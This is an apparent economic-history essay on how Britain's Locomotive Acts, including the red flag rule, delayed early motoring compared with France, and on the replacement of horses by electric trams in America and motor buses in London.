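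Opponents of the engines worried most about horses. Almost everyone who travelled by road in the countryside rode or drove a horse, and a frightened horse could throw its rider or overturn a carriage. Grey said that fatal accidents had happened and that engines were "formidable affairs in narrow lanes". Fellowes noted that some lanes were only 12 or 14 feet wide, so a nine-foot engine would block them. He proposed keeping engines off any road narrower than 20 feet, but Miles answered that this would bar them from Devon and Somerset, and the Commons rejected the idea.

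Other members were concerned about property. Henley asked why Parliament should let 14-ton engines onto country roads when many of the bridges were weak. Greenwood said small ratepayers would have to pay for the extra repairs. These members were defending people who used the roads and paid for them, and whose interests were as real as those of a coach company.

The danger of the engines is harder to judge. Wykeham Martin had a certificate from the local authorities that engines had been used in Rochester and Chatham for seven years without causing an accident. Colonel Sykes thought that horses shied more at heaps of stones by the roadside than at engines. Ayrton argued that a slow engine in London would obstruct traffic more than one going at 10 miles an hour, which was a good objection to the limit of 2 miles an hour. *Locomotives on Roads*, the bookseller Elton Engineering Books' description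 of a later parliamentary report, attributes many of the rules to public prejudice. Some of the fears were exaggerated, but Grey had reports of deaths, and he was willing to give up his power over engines if Parliament found another way to protect the public.

### Town bans and the campaign against the flag

Restrictions on hours continued under the 1865 Act. During the Commons debate, Ayrton and Grey had asked for some control over engines in large towns, and the Act gave that power to local authorities. Agnew found that London, Cambridge, Dover, Bury St Edmunds and Stoke-upon-Trent made new orders before the end of 1865. One allowed engines to move only between three and eight in the morning, and the others only overnight until six, seven or nine. In 1868 the Hampshire Chronicle reported a summer ban from seven in the morning to eight in the evening. The Act therefore freed farm engines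 mainly in the open country.

Parliament had passed the Act as a temporary measure and had to renew it each year. Attempts to replace it began in 1871, when the Earl of Dunmore introduced a bill in the Lords to end the requirement for a man with a flag and raise the speed limits to 8 miles an hour in the country and 4 in towns. According to Hansard, he called the man "a positive nuisance" who frightened horses that might otherwise have passed quietly. The slow pace also built up excess steam in the boiler, and letting it off made the noise that people complained about. Dunmore said that steam omnibuses had run in Paris at 10 miles an hour without trouble, a speed that the British limits prohibited.

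The Earl of Morley agreed with Dunmore about the flag, but peers disagreed about how much engines damaged the roads. Kinnaird said that an engine's broad wheels rolled the surface smooth and did less damage than a horse. The Earl of Kimberley had heard "grievous complaints" of roads that engines had ruined. The Lords sent the bill to a select committee, and the Act stayed in force.

In the Commons two years later, Cawley, a member for Salford, proposed speed limits of 8 and 5 miles an hour. His bill would have let an engine run without a licence if it emitted no smoke or steam and made no noise. Hansard records objections much like those of 1865. One opponent said an engine had broken through the surface of a road near his house about every fifty yards for eight miles, and put the cost of repairs at £100. Bruce, speaking for the government, thought the existing Acts needed changing but said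 Parliament knew too little to change them safely. Cawley withdrew the bill in exchange for an inquiry.

The resulting select committee reported in July 1873 and recommended a single, permanent Act to replace the existing laws. Even witnesses who opposed engines told it that horses soon got used to them, and it also heard evidence that the red flag itself frightened horses. The evidence was heavily one-sided, however. According to Hansard, a member pointed out in 1877 that 12 of the 15 witnesses had an interest in making or promoting road engines.

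The 1877 debate was on a bill from Colonel Chaplin, who wanted to replace the flag with a red hatband bearing the word "Locomotive" in white letters. He said all the manufacturers reported that the number of engines had grown faster in the past five years than ever before. Another member said that traction engines in Kent were nearly as common as carriers' carts. The Red Flag Act had therefore not stopped the spread of the machines it was meant to regulate, though they might have spread faster under looser rules.

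One speaker hoped to see light passenger engines running at nine or ten miles an hour. He blamed the road trustees for the failure of John Scott Russell's steam carriages near Glasgow in the 1830s. So by 1877 the case for changing the law already included a story of a promising vehicle stopped by hostile interests.

By this time road repairs had become the more serious dispute. Turnpike trusts were closing, and roads were losing the tolls that engine owners had paid. One member knew a road that had cost £23 a mile to maintain before a locomotive began to use it and now cost £119. In the Oswestry district, according to figures that Severne gave the Commons in 1878, the cost had risen from £26 to £500 a mile. Engines there had once paid £87 a year in tolls, and the business that ran them now paid 15 shillings in rates. Opponents chose these roads as bad examples, so the figures are a poor guide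 to the average road, but they help explain why a ratepayer might want engines restricted even if he had no fear for his horse.

### What the 1878 Act changed

The government took up the subject in 1878 as part of a wider bill on highways. Sclater-Booth, the minister in charge, had spent two years talking with makers and users of road engines, and said they had accepted some new restrictions in return for reforms. In committee on 9 July, the Commons abolished the flag and moved the third attendant from the front of the engine to its side, where he would help horses and carriages to pass. According to Hansard, Sclater-Booth said that everyone agreed on removing the flag.

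Members disagreed about moving the man. Colonel Beaumont wanted to dispense with him altogether, since an engine already had a driver and a stoker, and one of them could jump down when a horse needed help. Beresford Hope thought the flag unimportant but wanted the man out in front, because on a crooked lane a man beside the engine would reach a frightened horse too late. The Commons approved the government's clause by 185 votes to 76, but the final Act followed Beresford Hope's view and required the man to walk at least twenty yards ahead, without a flag.

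| | 1861 Act | 1865 Act | 1878 Act, in England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of attendants | Two | Three | Three |
| Person in front | None | On foot, at least 60 yards ahead, with a red flag | On foot, at least 20 yards ahead, no flag |
| Speed limit in the country | 10 mph | 4 mph | 4 mph |
| Speed limit in towns | 5 mph | 2 mph | 2 mph |
| Largest engine without special permission | 7 feet wide, 12 tons | 9 feet wide, 14 tons | 9 feet wide, 14 tons |
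| Who could restrict hours | Home Secretary | Town authorities | Town and county authorities |

The 1878 Act replaced the whole paragraph that had required the flag, and the new wording left it out. Many later accounts misdescribe this change. Worcester People and Places' *Early Restrictions on Mechanical Vehicles* (2023), for example, reports that the Act left it to local authorities to insist on a flag. The powers local authorities did gain were different. Counties as well as towns could now make byelaws on the hours when engines had to stay off the roads. Counties could also charge up to £10 a year for a licence, and road authorities could recover the cost of unusually heavy damage from whoever caused it.

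Some counties exceeded these powers and made byelaws that kept the flag requirement. West Sussex even required a second man with a flag behind the engine. These byelaws probably explain the belief that the Act had let counties choose whether to require a flag. A driver in such a county might still have had to follow a flag in practice.

The 1878 Act partly restored the system that farmers had fought in the 1860s by letting county authorities close their roads to engines for part of the day. It also kept the 1865 speed limits. The 1865 rules covered every road vehicle moved by steam "or any other than Animal Power", so when petrol cars reached Britain, the law treated them as traction engines until Parliament exempted light vehicles in 1896.

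## Motor cars in Britain, 1885 to 1914

Karl Benz built a working petrol car in Mannheim, Germany, in 1885. Autocar, a motoring magazine, estimates that Britain had perhaps six cars in 1895, with no British firm making them, and describes the country as a decade behind France and Germany. By 1914 Britain had nearly 400,000 motor vehicles in use. Historians disagree about how much the law was to blame for the slow start.

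### Why the law covered cars

The 1865 Act defined a locomotive so broadly that cars came under the same rules as traction engines. A car needed three attendants, one walking in front, and could go no faster than 4 miles an hour. In 1881 the Court of Queen's Bench confirmed that the definition covered even a steam tricycle. In April 1896 Lord Harris brought before the Lords a government bill to change the law. He called the definition the most serious obstacle to light vehicles and, according to Hansard, said the courts had applied it to everything except vehicles moved by a man's legs or a horse's.

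The British inventor Edward Butler, who had designed a petrol tricycle by 1885, wrote in The English Mechanic in 1890 that he had given up developing it because the authorities "do not countenance its use on the roads". Motorcycle Timeline's *1890-1899*, which quotes the letter, concludes that Britain lost the lead in both motorcycles and cars because of the law. The law may well have finally made Butler give up, but he was still some way from having a product. He had taken about four years to make the machine at all reliable, and he lacked the capital to produce it for sale. By 1890 Benz and another German engineer, Gottlieb Daimler, already had working vehicles.

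Importing a car was easier than building one, and a few people did so despite the law. Sources disagree about which imported car was the first. The Buchanan Report, a government study of traffic in towns, names a three-wheeled Benz of 1888. According to Motor Sport, Nicholson credits Henry Hewetson, the English agent for Benz, who had a car in the country by November 1894 and drove it illegally. The Science Museum Group favours Evelyn Ellis's Panhard, a French car with a Daimler engine. Ellis travelled 56 miles in it on 5 July 1895, a journey that would have taken at least 14 hours at the legal speed.

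The police sometimes enforced the law. In January 1896 a constable in Kent saw a Benz pass his cottage at what he took to be 8 miles an hour, set off after it and caught up half an hour later. He told the owner, a Mr Arnold, that three people should have been in charge of the car, with one walking in front. Motor Sport's *Red Flag* (2014) reports that the four charges brought 8 shillings in fines and £3 18s in costs. That was several weeks' wages for a labourer, though not much to a man who could afford a car. The greater deterrent was probably that nobody could use a car for regular business if every trip was an offence.

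### The campaign of 1895 and 1896

Sir David Salomons, an engineer who was then mayor of Tunbridge Wells, held an exhibition of motor vehicles there in October 1895 and founded the Self-Propelled Traffic Association to lobby for a new Act. Ellis lent his Panhard to the campaign and supported it by his own example. The Association also put on a show at the Crystal Palace in London, where the exhibits included a car that John Henry Knight of Farnham had commissioned from a local engineer in 1895. The National Motor Museum's *An 1895 Knight veteran car* describes it as one of the first purpose-built petrol vehicles to run on British public roads. It could do 8 miles an hour, and Knight never put it on the market.

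Harry Lawson's interest in motor cars was financial. He had made a fortune by launching bicycle companies with far more capital than they needed, and many of them collapsed after a year or two of high dividends. From late 1895 he formed companies to buy motor patents and make cars. The companies would be worth very little if using a car remained illegal. He also ran the Motor Car Club, which helped to publicise cars.

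The campaigners met little resistance in Parliament. The previous government had already drafted a bill, which Harris called a legacy, and Hansard records that five backbenchers introduced another in February 1896. At the second reading of the government's bill in the Commons on 30 June, Henry Chaplin, the minister in charge, said that England was "greatly behind other countries" and that foreigners held the main patents. He expected an enormous new trade like the one in bicycles. A. J. Mundella, who chaired a committee on petroleum, agreed, and thought legislation had already put Britain behind in electricity and the telephone.

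Two Irish MPs defended horses in the debate. Dr Tanner, in a partly comic speech, said his cab driver had asked a policeman not to let him vote for "those blessed autos". J. Daly feared that cars would ruin Irish horse breeding. According to Hansard, the other critics mostly worried about roads, as their predecessors had in the 1860s. Henry Hobhouse said the County Councils Association had accepted a weight limit of two tons, but that the Lords had since raised it to four, which would allow vehicles heavy enough to damage country roads. He wanted to start with small-scale experiments. The Commons gave the bill its second reading without a division. Any effort by the carriage trade or the railways to keep cars off the road in 1896 had no effect on this debate.

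Ministers admitted that they knew little about the machines. Harris said that officials had drafted the bill "in the dark", because Britain had no experience of light locomotives. The law they were changing was partly responsible for this inexperience. Because they knew so little, they left much to regulations, which were easier to revise than an Act.

### The Acts of 1896 and 1903

The UK Parliament's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* became law on 14 August and took effect three months later. It created a class of light locomotives, which weighed under three tons without load, fuel or water and gave off no visible smoke or vapour except by accident. They could draw at most one other vehicle, with a combined limit of four tons. The Act exempted light locomotives from the Locomotive Acts and classed them as carriages. They had to carry a bell or similar device, and a lamp at night, and county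 councils could keep them off weak bridges.

The speed limit was a late addition. Harris's version of the bill had only the ordinary rules against dangerous driving. In July members asked for a maximum in the Act itself, and the Commons settled on 14 miles an hour. According to Hansard, members also accepted an amendment from T. W. Russell that allowed the Local Government Board, the ministry responsible for local authorities, to set a lower limit. Sir John Dorington then proposed cutting the maximum to 10, but Chaplin asked him not to press the point while the subject was so new. The Board soon used its new power, and Grace's Guide gives its limits as 12 miles an hour for vehicles up to a ton and a half, 8 for those up to two tons, and 5 for anything heavier.

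Lawson's club marked the day the Act came into force, 14 November 1896, with a run from London to Brighton. Of 58 vehicles entered, 33 started and 13 arrived. The Act freed light vehicles from the remaining rule that someone had to walk at least twenty yards ahead. Parliament had already dropped the red flag in England in 1878, although many people have since believed that the run celebrated its end.

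Harris and Chaplin had already made this mistake before the run, when both told Parliament in the 1896 debates that the law still required a flag. Harris also got the distance wrong. The constable who stopped Arnold knew the law better, since he asked for a person in front but did not mention a flag. Worcester People and Places includes a story that Hewetson mocked the police by having his young son carry a tiny flag made from a pencil and an inch of red ribbon. If the story is true, the ribbon would have met a legal requirement only in a county whose byelaws still demanded a flag.

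Cars could soon go faster than the new limit of 12 miles an hour. The limit was generous for an ordinary car in 1896, since the finishers in long French road races had averaged 11.8 miles an hour in June 1895. By March 1900 the average was 30.8. Many British drivers ignored the limit, and police in some districts began to set speed traps.

Parliament responded with the *Motor Car Act 1903*, which raised the speed limit to 20 miles an hour from 1 January 1904. In return, motorists accepted that every car had to be registered with a council, for a fee of £1, and display its number so that they could be identified. Drivers had to be at least 17 and pay five shillings a year for a licence, but they did not have to take a test. The law's focus also moved from the type of vehicle to how people drove it. Reckless driving became an offence at any speed, and a driver who had an accident had to stop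 and give his name.

### What historians have said about the delay

D. Noble and G. Mackenzie Junner, who wrote a history for the motor manufacturers' trade association in 1946, held that the old law had set the British industry back. The economists Maxcy and Silberston, in *The Motor Industry*, also blame the earlier legislation for stifling the industry, which they say effectively began in 1896. The Buchanan Report's *The growth of motor traffic* (1963) claims only that the Acts stopped the car from taking root "for a few years". It adds that Parliament had passed them to protect the railways from steam coaches, but the debates of 1865 do not support this.

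S. B. Saul, in a 1962 article on the British motor industry to 1914, did not think the law had held the industry back. The economic historian James Foreman-Peck contrasts Saul's view with that of Noble and Junner in a footnote to his study of early engines. In *An American and European Technological Difference*, Foreman-Peck (2019) takes a position between them, writing that safety legislation and then patents repressed the early British industry, but that the petrol car's long-run success did not depend on accidents such as good roads or repressive laws.

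Those who think the law unimportant explain the slow start in other ways. Britain had cheap coal and very good steam engines, so its engineers had less reason than German or French engineers to develop gas or oil engines. Britain's large engineering firms mostly stayed out of car making. The firms that did make cars tended to care more about the technical quality of each car than about producing many cars cheaply.

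Coal-fired steam lorries remained in use in Britain long after steam cars had disappeared. Car making grew up around the bicycle trade in Coventry. According to Thoms and Donnelly's *The Coventry Motor-Car Industry*, routine assembly work there had still not replaced the specialised skills of craftsmen by 1914. The bicycle boom peaked in 1896, the year the law changed. Until then, the workshops best suited to making light vehicles had plenty of profitable work, so an earlier change in the law might not have tempted many of them into making cars.

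These explanations all concern the making of cars, whereas the law restricted their use. Cheap coal in Birmingham would not have stopped a rich enthusiast from buying a car in Paris in 1893, yet hardly anyone in Britain owned one. Once the law changed, many of the cars on British roads were French. The law is therefore a good explanation for the shortage of motorists before 1896, but a much weaker one for the shortage of manufacturers afterwards.

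### France, Germany and the United States

France led the world in motor cars in the 1890s. Panhard et Levassor worked out the basic design of the car, and De Dion-Bouton produced a much lighter engine. According to Foreman-Peck, engines before Daimler's weighed about 300 pounds per horsepower. Daimler reduced this to 90, and De Dion's 1895 engine reduced it to about 25.

France had no equivalent of the Locomotive Acts, and its officials were fairly easy to evade. When the Prefect of Paris tried to stop a race to Amsterdam, the organisers started earlier. Road races showed makers and buyers which designs worked. The Comte de Dion concentrated on petrol engines for cars after his own steamers failed to finish the Paris to Bordeaux race of 1895. No British maker could legally have held such a test before November 1896. But France also had the best roads in Europe, so the law alone cannot explain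 its lead.

Restrictive laws at home did not ruin the German car industry. Germans had invented the petrol car, but their officials considered the railways good enough and restricted road vehicles. Mainz refused to let a company run motor cabs, and in 1900 Berlin had only 24 registered private motor vehicles. Benz nevertheless made about 600 cars that year, because he could sell them elsewhere in Europe. A restrictive home market did much less damage to a maker with good export markets nearby. British makers could have exported too, but they were worse placed than Benz because they would have had to develop their cars on roads where driving at a useful speed was illegal.

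The United States had no national law like Britain's, but its makers also trailed those of Western Europe. Of the 21 vehicles chosen for the Paris to Rouen trial of 1894, 17 finished. A trial in Chicago the next year, in worse weather, attracted six vehicles, of which two finished. After 1900, American engineers were still working on problems that the French had already solved. Foreman-Peck blames a 45 percent tariff, which kept European cars out, and the slow spread of technical knowledge across a large, poorly connected country. Outside the cities, America had only about 200 miles of paved road.

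The United States was a rich country with no Red Flag Act, yet it was several years behind France. Without the Act, Britain might not have been so far behind, because it was a day's journey from Paris, had decent roads and charged no tariff on cars. French designs could therefore reach Britain quickly once people were free to drive them.

Figures for the early industry are patchy. The 1900 figures come from individual firms in Europe and from the census in the United States, where steam and electric cars then outnumbered petrol ones. The 1913 figures are the usual rounded estimates of all motor vehicles made.

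| | Output in 1900 | Output in 1913 |
|---|---|---|
| France | About 2,400 petrol cars from De Dion-Bouton, Panhard and Peugeot | 45,000 |
| Germany | 600 from Benz | 20,000 |
| Britain | No reliable count | 34,000 |
| United States | 4,192, of which 936 petrol | 485,000 |

American output rose to 21,692 in 1904 and 126,593 in 1909. After about 1904, Britain is better compared with France, which had a similar population and where cars were also a luxury. Britain made practically no vehicles in 1895, but by 1913 it was making about three quarters as many as France.

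### How fast Britain caught up

The number of cars in use is a better measure of the law's effect than the number made, because the law applied to drivers. Nobody could count British cars properly until registration began in 1904, and even then the records were poor. When a member of Parliament asked in 1916 how many commercial, public and private petrol vehicles had been on the register in July 1914, the Home Secretary replied that the information was not available (Hansard, 1916). The following estimates of private cars, to the nearest thousand, are therefore rough.

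| | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | Not known | 3,000 |
| 1902 | Not known | 9,000 |
| 1904 | 8,000 | 17,000 |
| 1907 | 32,000 | 31,000 |
| 1910 | 53,000 | 54,000 |
| 1914 | 132,000 | 108,000 |

In 1904 Britain had about half as many private cars as France, but it was only about two years behind, since France had passed Britain's 1904 total in 1902. By 1907 the two countries were level, and by 1914 Britain was ahead.

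A short delay produces a large gap when numbers are growing fast. Between 1904 and 1914 the number of British private cars rose by about 32 percent a year. While growth continues at that rate, a country that starts two years late has 43 percent fewer cars each year than it would otherwise have had. In 1904 Britain was two years late on the same path and its number of cars was growing faster, but an observer who compared the totals could easily have concluded that it had fallen hopelessly behind.

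Patent claims, not just the law, contributed to the remaining gap. Lawson's companies claimed that their patents covered every important part of the car and tried to charge other makers for using them. Herbert Austin, then at the engineering firm Wolseley, abandoned an early design because of one of these patents. The threat lasted until 1901.

Lawson's financing may have done as much harm as his patents. John Montagu, a motoring member of Parliament, told the Automobile Club in February 1900 that the patents were of "little or no value". According to the Veteran Car Run, he also said that Lawson floated the Great Horseless Carriage Company in May 1896 with a capital of £750,000, of which £500,000 went into the British Motor Syndicate, another of Lawson's companies. Investors who had expected factories got patents, and many were wary of cars afterwards. Lawson had done much to publicise the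 end of the old law, but he also helped to slow the industry that followed. British makers suffered most, since buyers could still get a French car.

### What a car cost

Few people could have afforded a car under any law. In the 1896 debate Tanner said that a car cost £250 and was bound to break down within a fortnight. In 1902 a small French car with one cylinder, a Renault or a De Dion-Bouton, sold in Britain for about £245. Simple American steam cars cost from £200, and French Gardner-Serpollet steam cars cost £600. A manual worker on 30 shillings a week earned £78 a year, so the small French car would have cost him more than three years' pay. Most households had less than £160 a year, the level below which people paid no income tax.

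A car was less of an extravagance for someone who already kept a horse and carriage. Foreman-Peck notes that keeping a horse for a year cost about as much as buying one. The London and South Western Railway paid £55 for a horse in the 1870s, which suggests that a horse cost roughly £55 a year to keep, excluding the carriage and coachman.

By comparison, the purchase price of a £245 car came to £49 a year over five years, the life Foreman-Peck uses for a car. Petrol cars in a British trial of 1902 averaged about 24 miles to the gallon, so a car that did 6,000 miles a year, also Foreman-Peck's figure, would need 250 gallons. That much petrol would cost £18 at 17.3 pence a gallon, a price Peugeot quoted in 1898. The total is £67 a year before tyres and repairs, which were both expensive. Switching to a car would probably have lost money for a person who kept one horse, but it could have saved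 money for someone who kept two or three, as a busy country doctor might.

Early buyers fit this pattern. Émile Levassor's customers in 1893 included six doctors, five travelling salesmen and three insurance agents. In 1900 a doctor in Brooklyn who drove 25 miles a day estimated that he saved $42 a month by using a car instead of horses. Petrol cost about 20 cents a gallon more in Europe, but this would have reduced his saving by only about $10 a month if his car did 16 miles to the gallon, the average for petrol cars in an American trial of 1901.

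Cars were so expensive in the mid-1890s that even France had few of them, probably well under a thousand. Cost cannot explain why Britain had far fewer, because Britain charged no duty on French cars and buyers in both countries faced similar prices. If Parliament had repealed the Locomotive Acts in 1885, Britain might have had several hundred more cars by 1896, almost all of them owned by enthusiasts and by professional people who travelled a lot. So few cars would hardly have affected the horse trade.

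### An estimate of the delay

The French figures help estimate what would have happened in Britain without the law. Levassor was selling cars to working professionals by 1893, and De Dion's light engine appeared in 1895. Ordinary British motorists could not start until November 1896. The law therefore delayed motoring by between one and four years, depending on when a car became worth having.

The later figures suggest a delay of similar length. Britain was about two years behind France in 1904. Without the law it might still have been slightly behind, because French roads were better and the leading makers were French. In that case the law caused a delay of closer to one year. But Britain was the richer country, and by 1914 it was about a year ahead of France. If it would have held that lead all along without the law, the delay in 1904 was about three years.

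The law probably delayed the use of cars in Britain by two or three years, though anything from one to four is a reasonable estimate. The effect had largely worn off by 1907. It may have lasted longer in manufacturing, where French firms had gained experience that British ones lacked, but the output figures cannot be used to separate the law's effect from those of Lawson's patents and the habits of British engineers.

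This estimate assumes that the car would have developed at the same pace abroad whatever Britain did, which is plausible because nearly all the important work took place in Germany and France. It also assumes that the law did not prevent British engineers from inventing a practical light car long before Benz. If it did, the delay could be much longer, and the 4 mile an hour limit of 1865 certainly gave them little reason to try. Such a car would most likely have been powered by steam. But Foreman-Peck considers the flash boiler, which turned water to steam almost instantly in very hot tubes, essential to the success of steam cars, and the Frenchman Léon Serpollet patented his only in 1887. French inventors, who were not subject to the British rules, had not produced a steam car that sold in significant numbers by then either.

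## Electric trams in America and motor buses in London

Early motorists mostly bought one car at a time, but trams and buses belonged to companies that owned hundreds or thousands of horses, and a single board of directors could decide to replace them all. American street railways (tram lines) changed from horses to electricity mainly between 1888 and 1900. London's bus companies changed from horses to petrol between 1905 and 1914. In both cases, the existing horse-drawn operators bought many of the new machines.

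### How the electric tram worked

Horse trams were slow and expensive. American Heritage's *Gems of Symmetry and Convenience* reports that most averaged five or six miles an hour and that a company needed five to ten horses for each car. A horse cost about $125, and few could do the work for more than three to five years. When a horse disease spread through the eastern cities in late 1872, some companies hired gangs of unemployed men to pull the cars.

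The cable car was the first mechanical replacement to have much success. A steam engine at a central station pulled a long loop of wire rope through the streets, and the rope pulled the cars at nine or ten miles an hour, even up steep hills. But a line often cost well over $100,000 a mile, so it could pay only on busy routes, and much of the engine's power went into moving the rope.

An electric tram ran on current from a wire above the street, supplied by a steam-driven generator at a power station. A pole on the tram's roof pressed a small wheel against the wire, and the current ran down to motors that turned the axles, then returned through the rails.

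Early inventors had trouble connecting the motors to the wheels. Most put the motor inside the car or on its platform and ran a belt or chain to the axle. Frank Sprague, a former naval officer who had worked for Thomas Edison, put the motor under the car, with one side resting on the axle and the other hanging from a spring. This let the motor move with the axle on rough track and kept the gears between them aligned.

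In 1887 Sprague agreed to equip a new 12-mile line in Richmond, Virginia, with a power station and 40 cars in 90 days. The hills were steeper than the contract allowed, and the motors overheated until he changed the gearing. The brushes, which carry current to the turning part of a motor, wore out so quickly that he used nine dollars' worth of brass a day until he switched to carbon. His staff tried some forty designs for the pole and wheel. Thirty cars were running by May 1888. Sprague lost about $75,000 on the job, but within two years the United States had more than 200 electric railways, and more than half of them used his firm's equipment.

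Scientific American's *Electric Street Cars Are More Efficient Than Horses* reported in June 1899 that running a car one mile in New York cost 17.89 cents with horses and 10.06 cents with electricity. The magazine attributed the saving to speed. A faster car covers more miles in a shift, which lowers the cost of the crew's wages per mile. Another comparison gives 8 to 11 cents a mile for horses and 1.5 cents for electricity, but the 1.5 cents probably covers little more than the power, since it is far below New York's full running cost.

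Electrical equipment also became cheaper. An 1894 newspaper item, *A Big Tumble in Price*, priced the equipment for one car, including two motors, at $1,000 to $1,200, down from $2,000 a year earlier. At New York's costs, a car that ran 100 miles a day would save $7.83 a day and repay $1,200 in about five months. The company also had to pay for wires, a power station and often stronger track, and the cost of these took much longer to recover.

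### How fast electricity replaced horses

The United States had 8,123 miles of street railway track in 1890, according to census figures in Hopkins and Bond's *Scientific American Reference Book*. About 16 percent of it was electric, and 70 percent used horses or mules. By 1902 the total had risen to 22,589 miles, of which 97 percent was electric and 1 percent still used animals.

The logistic formula gives the takeover time from the two electric shares. The ratio of electric to other track rose from 0.184 in 1890 to 32.7 in 1902, so its natural logarithm rose by 5.18 in 12 years, or 0.43 a year. Dividing 4.39 by 0.43 gives a takeover time of about ten years.

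These figures cannot show whether the change followed a logistic curve. The formula has two unknowns, a and b, so a logistic curve can be drawn through any two shares between zero and one. The estimated takeover time also depends on the choice of dates. If the electric share had reached 97 percent in 1899 and stayed there, the takeover time would have been under eight years, but the census figures for 1890 and 1902 would have been the same.

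*Street-railways*, a history of the lines in Massachusetts, gives yearly figures for the state. The last column of the table shows the shares on a logistic curve that passes through the 1890 and 1898 figures.

| Year | Miles worked by horses | Miles worked by electricity | Electric share | Share on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 451.5 | 160.9 | 26% | 26% |
| 1891 | 383.4 | 289.0 | 43% | 41% |
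| 1892 | 258.5 | 496.3 | 66% | 58% |
| 1893 | 163.0 | 711.1 | 81% | 73% |
| 1894 | 103.9 | 824.9 | 89% | 84% |
| 1896 | 49.7 | 1,241.3 | 96% | 95% |
| 1898 | 20.6 | 1,570.3 | 99% | 99% |

The curve fits fairly well, but the change was faster than the curve at first and slower later. The takeover time is six and a half years when calculated from the 1890 and 1898 figures, just over five years from 1890 and 1893, and nearly eight from 1893 and 1898.

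Much of the electric track was new. Nationally, electric lines gained about 20,700 miles between 1890 and 1902, while the whole network grew by about 14,500, so at least 70 percent of the gain came from growth in the network rather than from converting old lines. The market had also changed. Hopkins and Bond explain that nearly all the street railways of 1890 were in towns, whereas the 1902 census counted electric railways wherever they were.

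The track worked by horses fell by 95 percent, from 5,661 miles to 259, so horses would have nearly disappeared from the tramways even without this growth. A company could convert existing lines quickly. Boston's network grew by only 9 percent between 1889 and 1895, but its electric share rose from 12 to 88 percent, according to *Street-railways*.

### Why companies, developers and cities favoured electricity

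Electricity improved a horse tram company's existing business, since the company kept its routes, its passengers and its right to use the streets. Profits from horses were modest, and Invention & Technology's *Horse Power* reports that few lines had net earnings above 8 percent. Two horses could pull a car with at most 26 seats, whereas *Street-railways* describes electric cars more than twice as large, with heating and electric light.

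Electricity also ended the cost of replacing worn-out horses. Boston's West End Street Railway owned about 8,000 horses in 1888. If each worked for four years, the company had to buy 2,000 a year, which cost $250,000.

The West End's directors had almost decided on cable cars when its president, Henry Whitney, took some of them to Richmond. Cars often bunched together in a big city, and the general manager doubted that an electric system could start many of them on one stretch of track. One night Sprague lined up 22 cars on a section designed for four. The voltage fell from 500 to barely 200 and the lights dimmed, but every car moved off. Whitney then asked Boston's aldermen for permission to electrify.

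Whitney was also a property developer. According to *Street-railways*, the West End company began as a way to develop empty land in Brighton and Brookline, on the edge of Boston, and it absorbed the city's horse tram companies in 1887. The Brookline Historical Society reports that Whitney proposed to give land and $150,000 for a wider Beacon Street with a tramway down the middle. A tram that went twice as fast as a horse car roughly doubled how far people could live from work. Land that had been too far out for commuters became worth building on, so a developer could profit from a line even if its fares brought in little.

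Electrical manufacturers took risks to win this business. Sprague accepted half of his reduced payment at Richmond in the railway company's bonds, which made him one of its creditors. By 1894 competition was so strong that seven firms each sent a salesman when one manager asked for prices to equip a single car.

City governments controlled the streets, and most allowed electric trams. These were faster than horse-drawn trams, which let a crowded city spread outwards, and they left no manure. A private company paid for the work. Richmond's council had already allowed for power other than horses in the new line's franchise, and it approved electricity soon afterwards.

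Residents sometimes objected to electric trams. The Street Railway Journal reported in January 1894 that opponents in Philadelphia had petitioned against permission for them, but by then the city's companies were already building. Overhead wires were a particular difficulty. A contemporary description of Sprague's system, *Sprague Electric Railway*, suggested batteries for large cities where a company could not get the right to put up wires. Manhattan's lines used conductors in a channel under the street, which took more work to build. This probably helps explain why horses still covered a third of New York's car mileage in 1899, when they had almost gone from Boston's tramways.

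### London's first motor buses

London's bus companies could not buy a reliable motor bus until about 1905. The first regular motor service began in October 1899 between Kennington and Victoria, according to a London Transport Museum photograph record. The service used two German Daimlers with steel tyres and ended in December 1900. Commercial Motor's *Motorbuses in London* (1906) judged the vehicles too light and too weak for the work.

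The horse bus companies also experimented. In 1902 the London Road Car Company tried a steam bus with a cover to keep sparks off top-deck passengers, but withdrew it within three months. The London General Omnibus Company, the largest operator, imported a petrol-electric chassis from America in 1903. It was so wide that the General needed special permission to use it, and it burned too much petrol to go into service. The General also tried a single-deck steam bus, but it carried too few people to make a profit at London fares. A petrol bus delivered in December 1904 finally persuaded the directors, who ordered several makes in twos and threes to compare them.

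New companies adopted motor buses faster than the General. The London Motor Omnibus Company, which used the name Vanguard, started in March 1905 and had 58 buses by January 1906, when the General had 23. But on the day of the count, 19 of Vanguard's buses were under repair. So were 16 of the Road Car Company's 53, partly because one make had engines too small for London's hills, and the company was sending them back to Germany for replacement.

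The following figures combine police licence records with trade counts of buses in service, so the shares are approximate.

| Date | Horse buses | Motor buses | Motor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1904 | 3,551 | 20 | Under 1% |
| End of 1905 | 3,484 | 230 | 6% |
| End of 1906 | 2,964 | About 795 | 21% |
| July 1908 | 2,281 | 1,046 | 31% |
| End of 1909 | Not known | 1,049 | Not known |
| End of 1910 | About 1,100 | 1,097 | About 50% |
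| End of 1911 | Not known | 1,634 | Not known |
| November 1912 | Probably under 100 | 2,527 | Over 95% |

The horse bus figures up to 1906 come from Commercial Motor's *The Displacement of London's Horse Omnibus* (1907), and those for July 1908 come from Hansard (1908). The 1910 estimate is based on the London Museum's *London buses*, which gives equal numbers of horse and motor buses for that year. London had only eight motor buses at the start of 1904, according to Commercial Motor's *Motorbuses in London* (1907).

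Motor buses took about six years to go from 10 to 90 percent of London's buses, but their growth was very uneven. The ratio of motor to horse buses rose about twelvefold in 1905 and fourfold in 1906, then by only about 40 percent a year until 1910, and then more than fivefold a year. On a logistic curve, this ratio would grow at a constant rate. A takeover time calculated from only the first and last figures would not show the slowdown between 1906 and 1910.

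The number of motor buses hardly changed between July 1908 and the end of 1910, but horse buses kept disappearing. Electric trams and underground railways were taking their passengers. Buses of all kinds carried 42 percent of London's street traffic in 1903 and 31 percent in 1909, according to Commercial Motor's *The vindication of the motorbus*. The operator Thomas Tilling withdrew three horse buses for every two motor buses it introduced. At that rate, the 1,097 motor buses of 1910 would account for about 1,650 of the 2,450 horse buses lost since 1904. Trams and railways probably displaced the other 800 or so. A comparison of horse buses with motor buses leaves out trams and railways, and the innovation scholar Frank Geels criticises substitution curves for this sort of omission.

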